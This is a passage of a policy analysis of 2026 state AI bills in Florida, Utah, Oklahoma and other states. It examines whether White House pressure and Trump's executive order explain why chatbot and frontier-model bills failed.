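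The Senate passed SB 482 by 35–2 on 4 March, after committee votes of 10–0 and 18–0 (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights*, 2026). The House never took it up, and the bill died on 13 March. The House's own version, HB 1395, was assigned to four committees, but none of them heard it.

CCIA, the trade group that had opposed Oklahoma's AI Bill of Rights in 2024, wrote to the Florida Senate in January to object to the bill. Its state policy manager, Tom Mann, said the bill would add compliance costs "without delivering clear safety benefits". FSU Law mentions a more specific problem, that a company has to collect more personal data to check a user's age.

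Senator Erin Grall, a Republican, thought the bill was too weak. She wanted schools to get a parent's permission before giving a student an AI teaching tool, while the bill only let parents opt out. She later objected that parents could not sue. Oklahoma's schools law has both features Grall disliked, and no one voted against it.

### Why the Florida House refused

House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican from Miami, explained to reporters on 4 March that he thought the federal government should handle AI and that he trusted the White House to act "at the right time" to protect children. His communications director, Amelia Angleton, told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that states should not interfere with Trump's ability to lead on the issue.

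The Daily Signal's *White House Takes Stand Against DeSantis AI Bill* (2026) reported on 23 February, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had also contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. But by the same outlet's account, Perez was against the bill before he heard from the White House, so the contact cannot have caused his opposition. Trump's December order might have, since it came first.

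DeSantis tried again in a special session that opened on 28 April. The Senate passed a refiled version, SB 2D, 37–1, with only Grall opposed (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). Perez had already announced that the House would deal only with congressional maps. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills on first day* (2026) quotes his explanation that no House member had filed an AI bill before the session began, which doesn't explain much because the Senate was about to send the House its own bill.

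Perez also cited Trump's order that day. WLRN incorrectly described the order as preempting most state restrictions on AI, and Florida's legislators may have acted on the same misunderstanding.

Perez's feud with DeSantis, which had been going on since Perez became Speaker, is a good rival explanation. On the same morning, Perez also refused to take up the governor's bill on vaccine exemptions, which had nothing to do with Trump's AI order. If Perez wanted to show the House's independence from DeSantis, he had reason to stop both bills, and the order gave him a respectable argument for stopping the AI bill. I would not try to say how much each motive mattered, but the order was at least part of the reason Perez gave.

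The Florida House was more willing to act on data centers. In March it was considering SB 484, another of DeSantis's priorities. The bill's House sponsor, Griff Griffitts, added a provision letting state agencies sign non-disclosure agreements that would keep a company's plans secret for up to a year, according to WUSF (2026). Griffitts said he was trying to follow a White House pledge on electricity costs. Oklahoma took the opposite approach to secrecy with HB 2992, which requires developers to notify neighbors within 60 days of buying the land.

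Perez said in April that the state would have to act if Congress did not, according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. By November, Sam Garrison had succeeded him as Speaker. Garrison urged the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent, Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) reported in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*. *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (Soule, 2026) lists AI among the new legislative leaders' priorities for the next two years.

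Proposals had also become harsher. In September, Attorney General James Uthmeier called for criminal penalties against technology companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). Descriptions of SB 482 mention nothing as severe. DeSantis, Perez's old opponent, leaves office in January, so Garrison can take up AI in 2027 without giving DeSantis a victory.

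### Utah's HB 286

Utah is the clearest case of federal pressure on a particular bill. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman and former Google sales manager, sponsored HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, which dealt with frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a January version of the bill, covers models that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train and places most duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

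Such a developer would have had to:

- publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property;
- publish and follow a child protection plan, if it runs a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors are likely to use;
- report safety incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days, or to a public safety agency within 24 hours if a critical incident puts lives at imminent risk;
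- summarize for the state, normally every three months, the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. The penalty was up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Companies would have written these plans themselves and could have redacted trade secrets from the published versions. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) paraphrases Fiefia as telling a committee that the bill did not "micromanage algorithms". HB 286 would therefore have been a fairly light burden on companies that already publish safety plans. But a company could have complied with a weak plan, so the bill guaranteed less than its supporters sometimes implied.

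Fiefia spoke on the House floor about a teenager named Adam, evidently Adam Raine, who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. HB 286 fits that case better than Oklahoma's HB 3544 because it would have required OpenAI to have a child protection plan for ChatGPT.

### The White House memo

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Utah Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a memo titled *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Its one-sentence body states that the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it calls "unfixable" and contrary to its AI agenda. The memo contains no legal argument and does not mention the December order.

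Officials had also been pressing Fiefia privately. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 15 February cites a source who said the officials had talked to him several times over two weeks and urged him to drop the bill. They proposed no changes that would make it acceptable. According to the source, a White House official said there was nothing Fiefia could do to make him happy.

Days after the memo, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside on the floor. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that it never got a final vote before the session ended on 6 March. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill died in the Senate, a mistake perhaps made because the memo went to a senator.

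The people closest to the bill blamed the memo for its failure. Melissa McKay, policy director of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". The timing supports her account, since the bill had passed committee unanimously before the memo and stalled within days of it.

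House Speaker Mike Schultz was milder, saying he understood the administration's concerns and pointing to the risk of a state telling the federal government what to do on national security. Even before the memo, according to Cabrera, Utah's Republican leaders were wary of laws on how companies develop AI because they feared developers would leave the country. But they had let the bill pass committee without a dissenting vote, and the evidence that Washington changed the outcome is far stronger in Utah than in Florida.

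Republican Governor Spencer Cox of Utah objected to Trump's interference on 19 February, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). On 3 March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states. Their letter cited the exemptions in the December order, according to *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz.

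They had a point. Half of HB 286 was about child safety, one of the exempt subjects. The other half, on catastrophic risk, was not exempt. If the White House had objected only to that half, it could have asked Fiefia to remove it, but according to Axios, nobody did.

Representative Maynard relied on the same exemption when he judged that his Oklahoma bills would not offend Trump. But protections for children did not guarantee the administration's tolerance, since the White House reportedly opposed bills in Utah and Florida that contained them. Those bills also went well beyond child safety, and Maynard's did not cover frontier developers, so he may still have been right.

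### What Utah passed, and what it rejected

Utah's Legislature finished work on two AI regulation bills on 5 March, and Governor Cox signed both later that month. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) incorrectly reported on 11 March that the session had ended without passing any of the AI regulation bills it had debated.

The more important bill is HB 276, by Representative Ariel Defay, a Republican from Kaysville. The House passed it 66–0 and the Senate 23–3, according to the bill tracker of the Better Utah Institute, a nonprofit. Cox signed it on 24 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), contains two new acts.

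One Utah law deals with fake sexual images of real people. A service that generates such images must first get verified consent from the person shown and keep a record of it for at least seven years. Victims can sue, and websites that host the images must remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint. Oklahoma's HB 1364 of 2025 punishes the person who shares the image, while Utah's law also applies to the company whose software made it. Companies won a wide safe harbor for those that adopt and follow certain safeguards.

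The other act is Utah's rule on marking AI-made content. It works in stages:

1. A company whose generative AI system has more than a million monthly users must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio that the system makes or substantially changes. The rule does not cover text.
2. Social media sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must detect markers that follow common technical standards, and let people inspect them. They may not knowingly strip them out.
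3. Makers of cameras and phones must add similar data to what their devices record, starting with devices they produce for sale in Utah in 2028. They may let users turn this off.

The state can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation. An AI company's marker must contain either a digital signature that can prove whether AI made the content or "the name of the capture device manufacturer". The second option makes little sense for an AI-made picture, which has no capture device, and the Legislature may have carried it over from the rule for cameras.

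If the group that made the fake hug between Mike Mazzei and Hillary Clinton had used a large video generator under a law like Utah's, the file would have carried a marker that viewers on a large social media site could see by opening a panel. Someone who just watched the ad would have seen no label, and a mailer with a still from it would have carried no marker. Utah's rule is therefore more useful to a reporter or a rival campaign checking a suspicious video than to most voters. Anyone could read the label proposed by the Oklahoma Ethics Commission, but it would depend on the honesty of whoever made the ad.

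HB 276 places more duties directly on AI developers than any Oklahoma law does, and it requires them to disclose some information. But the reports of White House opposition in Utah are about HB 286. The Trump administration was evidently not trying to stop every state AI law that affected developers.

The second law, by Cullimore, makes clear that defamation law covers AI-made content. The Better Utah Institute's tracker shows that it passed 26–0 and 73–0 and that Cox signed it on 26 March. According to Cabrera's description in February, the bill also recognized a person's exclusive right to their own identity in non-commercial content and gave publishers ten days after a complaint to take down defamatory material. Oklahoma Representative Neil Hays's HB 3299 addressed much the same harm, but with criminal penalties.

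### Utah's chatbot bill beside Oklahoma's SB 1521

Fiefia's second bill, HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, matches the Oklahoma bills much more closely than HB 286 does. Schultz had said the House would "for sure" go ahead with it, and the House passed it 68–1 on 20 February, eight days after the memo. It failed in the Senate 12–15 on 5 March.

| | Utah HB 438 | Oklahoma SB 1521 |
|---|---|---|
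| Products | Companion chatbots | Conversational AI in general |
| Disclosure | Repeated reminders to minors that they are talking to an AI | Minors must learn that they are talking to an AI |
| Self-harm | No content that encourages it; crisis resources for users who mention it | Safeguards against it |
| First chamber | House, 68–1 | Senate, 43–0 |
| Second chamber | Senate, failed 12–15 | House, 90–0, with amendments |
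| End | Lost a floor vote | Senate never voted on the House's version |

The Utah bill became milder over time. Cabrera reported in February that it required a reminder every hour, but an AI-written summary of the final version on the Better Utah Institute's tracker says every three hours. That version would also have given parents tools to set time limits or turn the chatbot off, while Oklahoma's HB 3544 offered parents no choice.

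HB 438 needed 15 votes in the 29-member Senate, and it would have failed even if the two absent senators had voted for it. The Senate had accepted some AI rules the day before, when it passed HB 276 by 23–3. Cullimore, who had received the White House memo, was HB 438's floor sponsor. None of this suggests that White House pressure defeated the bill, though some senators may have seen the memo as a reason for caution.

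Opponents of HB 438 at least had to vote against it. Oklahoma senators could let SB 1521 die without anyone having to explain why.

### Utah since the session

After the session, Fiefia said he would work with industry to refine HB 286, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. He then ran for the state Senate and beat the sitting senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary on 23 June with 69.5 percent of the vote. Many things decide a primary, but defying the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning this one. By late November he was senator-elect.

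Congress may settle the matter before he can. The House's FRONTIER Act would set federal rules at the same threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from setting their own requirements for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which make up most of HB 286. It would keep state rules that protect minors. A revision that Representative Lori Trahan published on 19 November would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast.

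Cox has asked Congress to do much of what HB 286 would have done. In September he called for mandatory incident reports, protection for employees who raise concerns and independent evaluations of advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. On the same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Rikard-Bell (2026) reported in *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out* that Utah legislators are also planning new limits on AI in election campaigns for their 2027 session.

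### The three states side by side

| State | Main bill | How far it went | Where it stopped | Reported federal pressure | AI laws passed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | SB 1521, conversational AI and minors | Passed both chambers in different versions | Senate, with no vote on the House's version | None in Eger's story | SB 1734 on schools, among others |
| Florida | SB 482, AI Bill of Rights | Passed Senate 35–2, then 37–1 as SB 2D | House, with no hearing | Contact with the Speaker, according to unnamed sources | No comprehensive law |
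| Utah | HB 286, frontier AI and child safety | Unanimous House committee | House floor, with no final vote | Memo of 12 February and talks with the sponsor | HB 276 on marking and intimate images; defamation law |

In all three states, a few leaders could stop the main bill without a recorded vote. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that legislators believed in these bills, but that people at a "choke point in politics" got "cowed and intimidated". Carson campaigns for AI regulation, so he has an interest in that account. It fits Utah well, but in Florida, Perez seems to have opposed the bill willingly.

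### Virginia and the broadband money

The order could also work through money. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, says the threat to withhold broadband funds influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. If that is right, the case is important because Democrats controlled both of Virginia's chambers and the governor's office in 2026, so the White House could not appeal to party loyalty there as it could in Utah.

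The claim is plausible because Virginia's original BEAD allocation was about $1.48 billion, nearly twice Oklahoma's. But MultiState's public summary names no legislator who changed course or bill that died for this reason.

Virginia legislators also kept working on AI after Trump signed the order. In mid-February, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) listed Virginia among the states where chatbot bills had just crossed from one chamber to the other, so at least one chamber was willing to pass AI bills two months after the order threatened states' federal funding. Virginia had other reasons for caution about broad AI laws. Its governor at the time, the Republican Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI systems in March 2025, nearly nine months before the order.

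Virginia's regular session ended only days after the Commerce Department missed its deadline for the list of onerous laws, so legislators there, like Oklahoma's, had to guess which bills were safe. A vague threat can discourage more bills than a precise one because legislators can't be sure that any bill is safe. For now, though, the evidence from Virginia is mainly an informed observer's opinion that the threat worked.

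### Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska

Republican-run Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa all passed laws in 2026 on how chatbots deal with people, especially children. Levy lists them alongside Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon. Nebraska's Legislature has only one chamber, so a bill there cannot stall between two chambers' versions, as Oklahoma's SB 1521 did. Idaho and Iowa have two chambers, like Oklahoma, and still passed their laws.

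Levy writes that states passing chatbot laws commonly want a notice that the user is talking to an AI, limits on how chatbots interact with minors, parental controls, and privacy for what people tell a chatbot. SB 1521 contained the first two. It was an ordinary bill for 2026, so its subject alone cannot explain why it failed.

These states acted while federal pressure continued. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 April that White House officials had spoken to legislators in several Republican-led states to push for changes to AI bills. One Republican legislator complained of "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be". A source close to AI policy told The Daily Signal that "it will happen in every state". A White House official told the same outlet that the administration wanted partners for its national framework, which would protect children.

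Because of the White House's assurance about child protection, a legislature could pass a chatbot law for children's safety without openly defying Trump. That may be why these laws spread among Republican-led states while bills like HB 286 did not.

Some Republican sponsors saw no conflict between Trump's order and even broader state laws. In 2025, before the order, Texas passed a law that requires state agencies to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system and bans collecting biometric identifiers without consent. Its author, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, told Bloomberg Government that he was not particularly worried about the federal review because the law was "well within the intent" of the White House's framework. He thought states did best when they banned specific uses of AI and left theoretical risks alone. Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, signed a narrow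 measure of that sort in 2026, which requires human review when health providers use automated systems to process claims.

### The states that went furthest

Democratic-led states went beyond chatbots. By mid-June, Illinois legislators had sent their governor a bill requiring developers of large models to have an independent auditor check that they follow their own safety policies. Connecticut had passed rules on companion chatbots and on AI in hiring, and California was considering a ban on firing workers based solely on an AI system's decision. Colorado now requires companies to tell people when AI influences a decision about a job, a home or a loan. That law is weaker than the 2024 version that Trump criticized in his order, but Levy attributes the weakening to pressure from the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis.

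## Whether Trump's order explains Oklahoma's result

Levy's account of Colorado illustrates that a state can weaken or drop an AI bill after Trump's order for reasons of its own. Oklahoma had at least three possible reasons: the Senate left other bills unfinished too, businesses and some senators had doubts about the bills' texts, and the Legislature had rarely passed AI bills before. There is more evidence for each of these than for the idea that the order frightened lawmakers, but none fully explains why the Senate let SB 1521 die.

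### What Oklahoma officials said about the order

Representative Daniel Pae, the Lawton Republican who co-led the 2023 study of AI, appears to be the only Oklahoma legislator who publicly discussed the order around the time Trump signed it. He told Ponca City Now that it would "essentially pre-empt our ability to govern in this space", which he strongly opposed. He also said it was early and that lawmakers would see how the administration enforced the order. That remark is the closest thing to direct evidence that the order slowed anyone down, since waiting to see can turn into doing nothing. But Pae wanted states to keep legislating, and he sat in the House, which later passed all four main bills.

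In February, KGOU reported that Republican and Democratic leaders in Oklahoma supported regulating AI but agreed that "spotty state legislation" was not the solution. That sounds like Trump's complaint about fifty sets of rules. However, the story does not mention the order, and one of the leaders, Senate Democratic leader Julia Kirt, argued that Oklahoma had to act as long as Congress did not.

The other was House Speaker Kyle Hilbert, who said he was "very concerned" about AI. He predicted that voters in the governor's race might see a video of a candidate and not know whether it was real. This happened about three months later with the ad of Mike Mazzei hugging Hillary Clinton. The House still never voted on HB 3299, the bill that dealt with such ads. Hays had heard that the bill lacked the votes, not that it conflicted with federal policy.

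Lonnie Paxton, the Senate's president pro tempore, is more important because the four bills stopped in his chamber. In the closing statement that Oklahoma Farm Report published, he called the session successful and praised its "meaningful laws". He does not appear to have explained what happened to the chatbot bills, or to have cited the order against any Oklahoma bill. Attorney General Drummond, whose office would have enforced both chatbot bills, does not appear to have done either.

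Committee members also had chances to raise Trump's order, but Citizen Portal's summaries of two hearings on SB 1521 and one on HB 3544 don't mention it. At the February Senate hearing on SB 1521, senators asked about age checks, definitions and penalties, according to *Senate committee advances bill to bar minors from AI companions until 18* (2026). At the April hearing on HB 3544, they asked about parental consent and enforcement, according to *Committee advances ban on AI social companions for minors, citing safety concerns* (2026). The summaries, including the one of the House hearing on SB 1521, are short and machine-written, so they could easily have missed a remark, but at least one would probably have included a serious argument about federal retaliation.

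Such arguments came up in other states. On 23 March, the trade group NetChoice, which represents large internet companies, told a Tennessee Senate committee that a pending bill would put the state "in conflict with a clear federal policy favoring AI deregulation", according to NetChoice's *Testimony In Opposition to Tennessee SB 2171* (2026). The Oklahoma Senate voted 43–0 to pass SB 1521 the same day. Utah had the White House memo, and Florida's Speaker cited the order himself. No comparable document or statement has surfaced in Oklahoma.

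That silence doesn't rule out a private phone call. Axios reported in April that White House officials had spoken to legislators in several Republican-led states, and Oklahoma could have been one of them. An Oklahoma leader who took such a call could have acted on it without leaving evidence, because he only had to keep a bill off the floor schedule.

### Maynard's view of his own bills

Representative Maynard announced his three bills on 15 January, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026). Trump had signed the order five weeks earlier, but it clearly did not deter Maynard, who used three of his eight bills for the year on AI.

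Maynard told Eger that his bills were compatible with Trump's wishes because the order makes exceptions for protecting children and because none of the bills regulated businesses' use of AI. The second reason fits HB 3545 well. Maynard stressed in KRMG's *OK lawmaker pushes AI safeguards with 3 new House bills* (2026) that it covered only state government. The bill would have required state call centers that used AI to tell callers so, and agencies to report each year which AI systems they used. The order also exempts states' own use of AI, so HB 3545 was better protected than Maynard claimed.

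The same reason is weaker for HB 3544. The bill would have regulated companies that offer companion chatbots, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, though it did not restrict how a bank or a store uses AI. Its protection came from the order's exemption for children's safety laws. But that exemption only limits the recommendation to Congress, as legislators could have read on the day of the signing in Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025).

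A sponsor's confidence is poor evidence of what Senate leaders thought, since they may have read the order more cautiously. But Maynard had tried to advance the bills and knew what resistance they met. He told Eger that he had "to do a lot of education with people" on why Oklahoma needed them. This suggests his colleagues were unconvinced or unfamiliar with the subject rather than afraid of a lawsuit. He also plans to write new versions of some of the ideas, which he would have less reason to do if he thought the White House had stopped the bills.

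The results also fit badly with fear of the order, which should have hurt the most exposed bills most. HB 3545 dealt with an exempt subject but never got a Senate hearing, and HB 3546 stalled even though it required nothing of companies. Governor Stitt approved SB 546, the privacy law, in March, although it puts duties on private companies and fits none of the exemptions. The House also passed SB 1734, which was openly about AI, 89–0 the day before the deadline, so leaders were not avoiding every bill on the subject.

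SB 1521 is the hardest bill to fit to the theory that Trump's order explains the result. The Senate approved it unanimously in March, well after Trump signed the order. Anyone who blames the order for the bill's death has to explain why it would have worried senators about this kind of bill in May but not in March. White House pressure in April could explain that, but there is no evidence that anyone applied it to Oklahoma.

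### What lawmakers could know before they adjourned

Before the Senate adjourned for the year on 14 May, legislators who feared the order could have pointed to its text, the White House's campaign against Utah's HB 286 and the $370 million in leftover broadband money. Those who wanted to go ahead could have pointed to David Sacks's assurance about child safety and to the Commerce Department's missed deadline of 11 March for the list of onerous laws.

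In March the White House released its legislative framework, following the order's instruction to draft a recommendation for Congress. Oklahoma Business Voice's *White House unveils national AI framework, asks Congress for single federal standard* (2026) described it to Oklahoma readers on 20 March. The White House asks Congress to preempt conflicting state laws and argues that the framework will work only if it applies uniformly across the country. Existing agencies would regulate AI in their own sectors, and there would be no new AI regulator. But the first of the six priorities the outlet lists is protecting children and empowering parents, and another includes keeping data centers' power costs off household bills.

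An Oklahoma senator could reasonably have seen this as a reason to wait, because Congress might soon replace whatever the state passed, or as a reason to go ahead, because the White House had just endorsed the aims of the chatbot bills and HB 2992.

Waiting for Congress was not a promising plan, though. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November, attorneys general from both parties opposed another attempt, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*. Republican leaders and the White House then tried to add a pause on state laws to the annual defense bill, but this failed the same week Trump signed the order, Roll Call reported. By late March, WYSU's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) was describing states as frustrated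 with Washington and already passing dozens of AI laws.

| Date | Federal development | Before the Oklahoma Senate adjourned? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs the order | Yes |
| 11 March 2026 | Commerce misses the deadline for its list of onerous laws | Yes |
| 20 March 2026 | Oklahoma Business Voice reports the White House's request for a single federal standard | Yes |
| June 2026 | U.S. House members propose a three-year preemption of state laws on model development | No |
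| 3 September 2026 | NTIA announces another round of BEAD construction | No |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would keep more protective state laws | No |

The later events cannot have influenced the session. Eger found no enforcement by mid-June, but legislators in April could not have known there would be none. The June proposal in Congress came too late to give them a reason to wait, and Eger reported that it drew "withering criticism" from key members of both parties.

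By early December, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws, so any legislators who held back in the spring to see what Washington would do would still be waiting. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an August opinion article, complained that members of Congress were fighting over whether states should be able to legislate on AI at all, at the expense of work on federal rules.

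### Bills that "got caught up in the Senate"

Maynard said that his bills, like a lot of others, "got caught up in the Senate". At least one well-supported bill on a different subject also stalled there. HB 3173 would have let regulators approve converting abandoned oil and gas wells to geothermal energy or underground storage. *Energy Geography Determines Compute Geography* (Birdwell and Æ, 2026), a newsletter that Birdwell writes with an AI system, reports that the House passed the bill 85–6 and that it reached the Senate's General Order on 28 April but never got a floor vote. The Farm Bureau and the Sierra Club both supported the bill, which was unrelated to Trump's order.

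The two chambers were also quarreling. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmakers send hundreds of measures to governor* (2026) mentions a "kerfuffle" over supposedly broken agreements and misunderstandings on key issues. If senators were angry with the House, they might have been slow to help with House members' bills. But the Senate passed dozens of House bills in the last days before the deadline, so it was not holding up House bills in general.

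A shortage of time does not explain SB 1521's failure well either. An early budget agreement allowed senators to adjourn on 14 May, with 15 days of the constitutional session unused. They still had time that day to accept House amendments to other bills. As late as 30 April, AI Law Wiki's *News-Oklahoma-AI-Bills-April-2026* (2026) described SB 1521 as headed to the governor, so its failure surprised at least some people following it.

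The Senate's habit of leaving bills behind therefore explains how an AI bill could die with almost no opposition on record, but not why leaders left these bills behind and called others. They must have had some reason, even if it was only that nobody pushed hard enough for them.

### How AI bills compared with other bills

According to the House, 17 percent of the bills introduced in 2026 passed. In 2025, lawmakers filed 3,273 bills and 499 of them, or 15 percent, became law. KGOU's *Almost 500 bills set to become Oklahoma law* (2025) called that fairly normal. Because most bills in Oklahoma fail, a list of failed AI bills means little unless their failure rate is compared with that of other bills.

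A fair comparison of AI bills needs a counting rule that does not depend on how the bills turned out, such as counting every bill in a legislative tracker's AI category. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* has 18 for Oklahoma's 2026 session. Only one of them (6 percent), SB 1734, is also on the House's list of measures passed.

However, eight of the 18 had carried over from 2025, while the House's figure is for bills introduced in 2026. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *House Completes Bill Filing for 2026 Session* (2026) counted 1,578 new House bills and more than 1,600 older House measures that were still eligible. Without the carryovers, the AI rate is 1 in 10.

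The tracker's category also leaves out HB 3244, the theft law that covers AI, and HB 3299, Hays's failed bill on synthetic media. With both included, 2 of 12 bills became law, or 17 percent, the same rate as for all bills.

| Count | Became law | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI bills on LegiList | 1 | 18 | 6% |
| AI bills on LegiList filed in 2026 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| The same, plus HB 3244 and HB 3299 | 2 | 12 | 17% |
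| All bills introduced in 2026 (House figure) | – | – | 17% |
| All bills filed in 2025 | 499 | 3,273 | 15% |

Two additions can move the rate from 10 percent to 17, so the rate is weak evidence. If each of ten AI bills had an ordinary 17 percent chance of passing, independent of the others, one or none would still pass about 47 percent of the time. With 18 bills, that chance falls to about 16 percent, which is still not surprising. We can't tell from these numbers whether being about AI hurt the bills a little or not at all.

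The mix of bills also matters. Democrats sponsored at least five of the 18, including one on AI in health insurance decisions and one on personalized grocery prices, and Democratic bills have poor odds in a Legislature with such large Republican majorities. Another failed bill would have created a research hub for gas, AI and space, which is not the kind of measure Trump was trying to discourage.

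Even with many more bills, this comparison would also be limited because it starts from the day of filing, when most bills have little support. At least five of the ten new AI bills passed their first chamber, none with more than two votes against, and only one of those became law. A better test would follow every 2026 bill that passed one chamber almost unanimously and count how many became law. If well over one in five did, the AI bills would seem to have had bad luck or met unusual resistance, though five bills would still be a very small sample.

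### Business objections and the State Chamber's poll

Businesses had a clearer motive than Paxton or the White House to stop HB 3544, and an article in Oklahoma Business Voice, the State Chamber's news outlet, reported Madeline Mitchell's warnings about it. But according to the same article, Mitchell applauded SB 1521 for its safeguards on self-harm and mental health and its parental controls. If her views are a guide to what Oklahoma businesses wanted, they should have been fairly content with SB 1521, yet it stalled.

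The outlet's March 2026 poll shows why a cautious legislator might not have seen the chatbot bills as an easy win. According to Oklahoma Business Voice, 32.1 percent of respondents supported and 30.0 percent opposed limits on chatbots that imitate human relationships and are accessible to minors. The remaining 38 percent took neither side. But strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by almost four to one, 20.0 percent to 5.2 percent.

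The poll deserves little weight. Even with a random sample of 350 people, the margin of error on the gap between the two sides would be about eight points, far more than the two-point lead. The poll's sponsor represents businesses that such laws could affect, and the published article omits the pollster's name, the margin of error and the full wording of the questions. A parent could also oppose keeping minors off a product, as HB 3544 would have done, but want safeguards added to it, as SB 1521 would have done, and the question as described doesn't distinguish between the two.

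Other answers in the poll suggest something different. Asked for the most important safeguard, voters most often chose keeping humans in charge of important decisions, followed by protecting children from harmful chatbots. Oklahoma Business Voice took the top choice as a sign that transparency and human accountability in state government were a lasting political theme. Yet only 29.1 percent supported making agencies disclose their use of AI, and the article does not give the share opposed.

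Doubts about the drafting are better documented, since senators voiced them in public. At the February hearing on SB 1521, Hamilton said companies might have users upload a government ID through an outside service, but he had no answer yet for adults who use their own ID to let a child in. His draft would also have made users verify their age again every 30 minutes, partly to remind them that they were talking to a machine. The committee approved the bill 8–0 but asked him to refine the age checks and find out whether the attorney general needed more resources to enforce it.

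The next versions fixed much of this, but having two chatbot bills created a new problem. In April, Representative Alonso-Sandoval asked Maynard how SB 1521 would work alongside HB 3544, and Maynard explained that they covered different kinds of chatbot. A senator who had not followed both bills might still have wanted the sponsors to combine them first.

Hart Brown, the Saxum executive, told Oklahoma Business Voice that legislators were interested in AI but hesitant to write something that might be wrong. The Senate also set up a committee to study AI's impact, according to Birdwell and Æ. That gave the Senate an easy reason to put off legislating on AI. This would explain the lack of urgency around all four bills better than business opposition does, because HB 3545 and HB 3546 would cost private companies little or nothing.

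### The record before the order

The strongest reason to doubt that the order was decisive is that most of Oklahoma's AI bills had also failed in 2024 and 2025. By a rough count, 1 of 9 AI bills passed in 2025, a similar rate to the 2 of 12 new ones that passed in 2026. The 2025 count consists of HB 1364, the law on sexual deepfakes, which passed, and the eight bills that failed to pass that year and carried over.

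In some ways the Legislature became more active after the order. Maynard's three bills and SB 1521 all passed their first chamber, unlike the four regulatory bills of 2025 discussed earlier. Governor Stitt had long been enthusiastic about AI. Before the session, The Frontier, an Oklahoma newsroom, reported that he had expected it to make government more efficient and had wanted the state to lead in autonomous technologies. Yet by June he was threatening to call a special session to restrict AI in campaign ads. A Republican governor would be unlikely to do that if he thought Trump's order had ruled out state action on AI.

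The order could still have had a smaller effect. Public worry about chatbots and children grew a lot in 2025, so without the order Oklahoma might have passed more in 2026 than it had before. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska did pass chatbot laws. But those states faced the same order and the same threat to their broadband funds, so the order alone cannot explain why Oklahoma's Senate did not pass such laws when their legislatures did. At most, it may have made Senate leaders a little more comfortable leaving the bills for another year.
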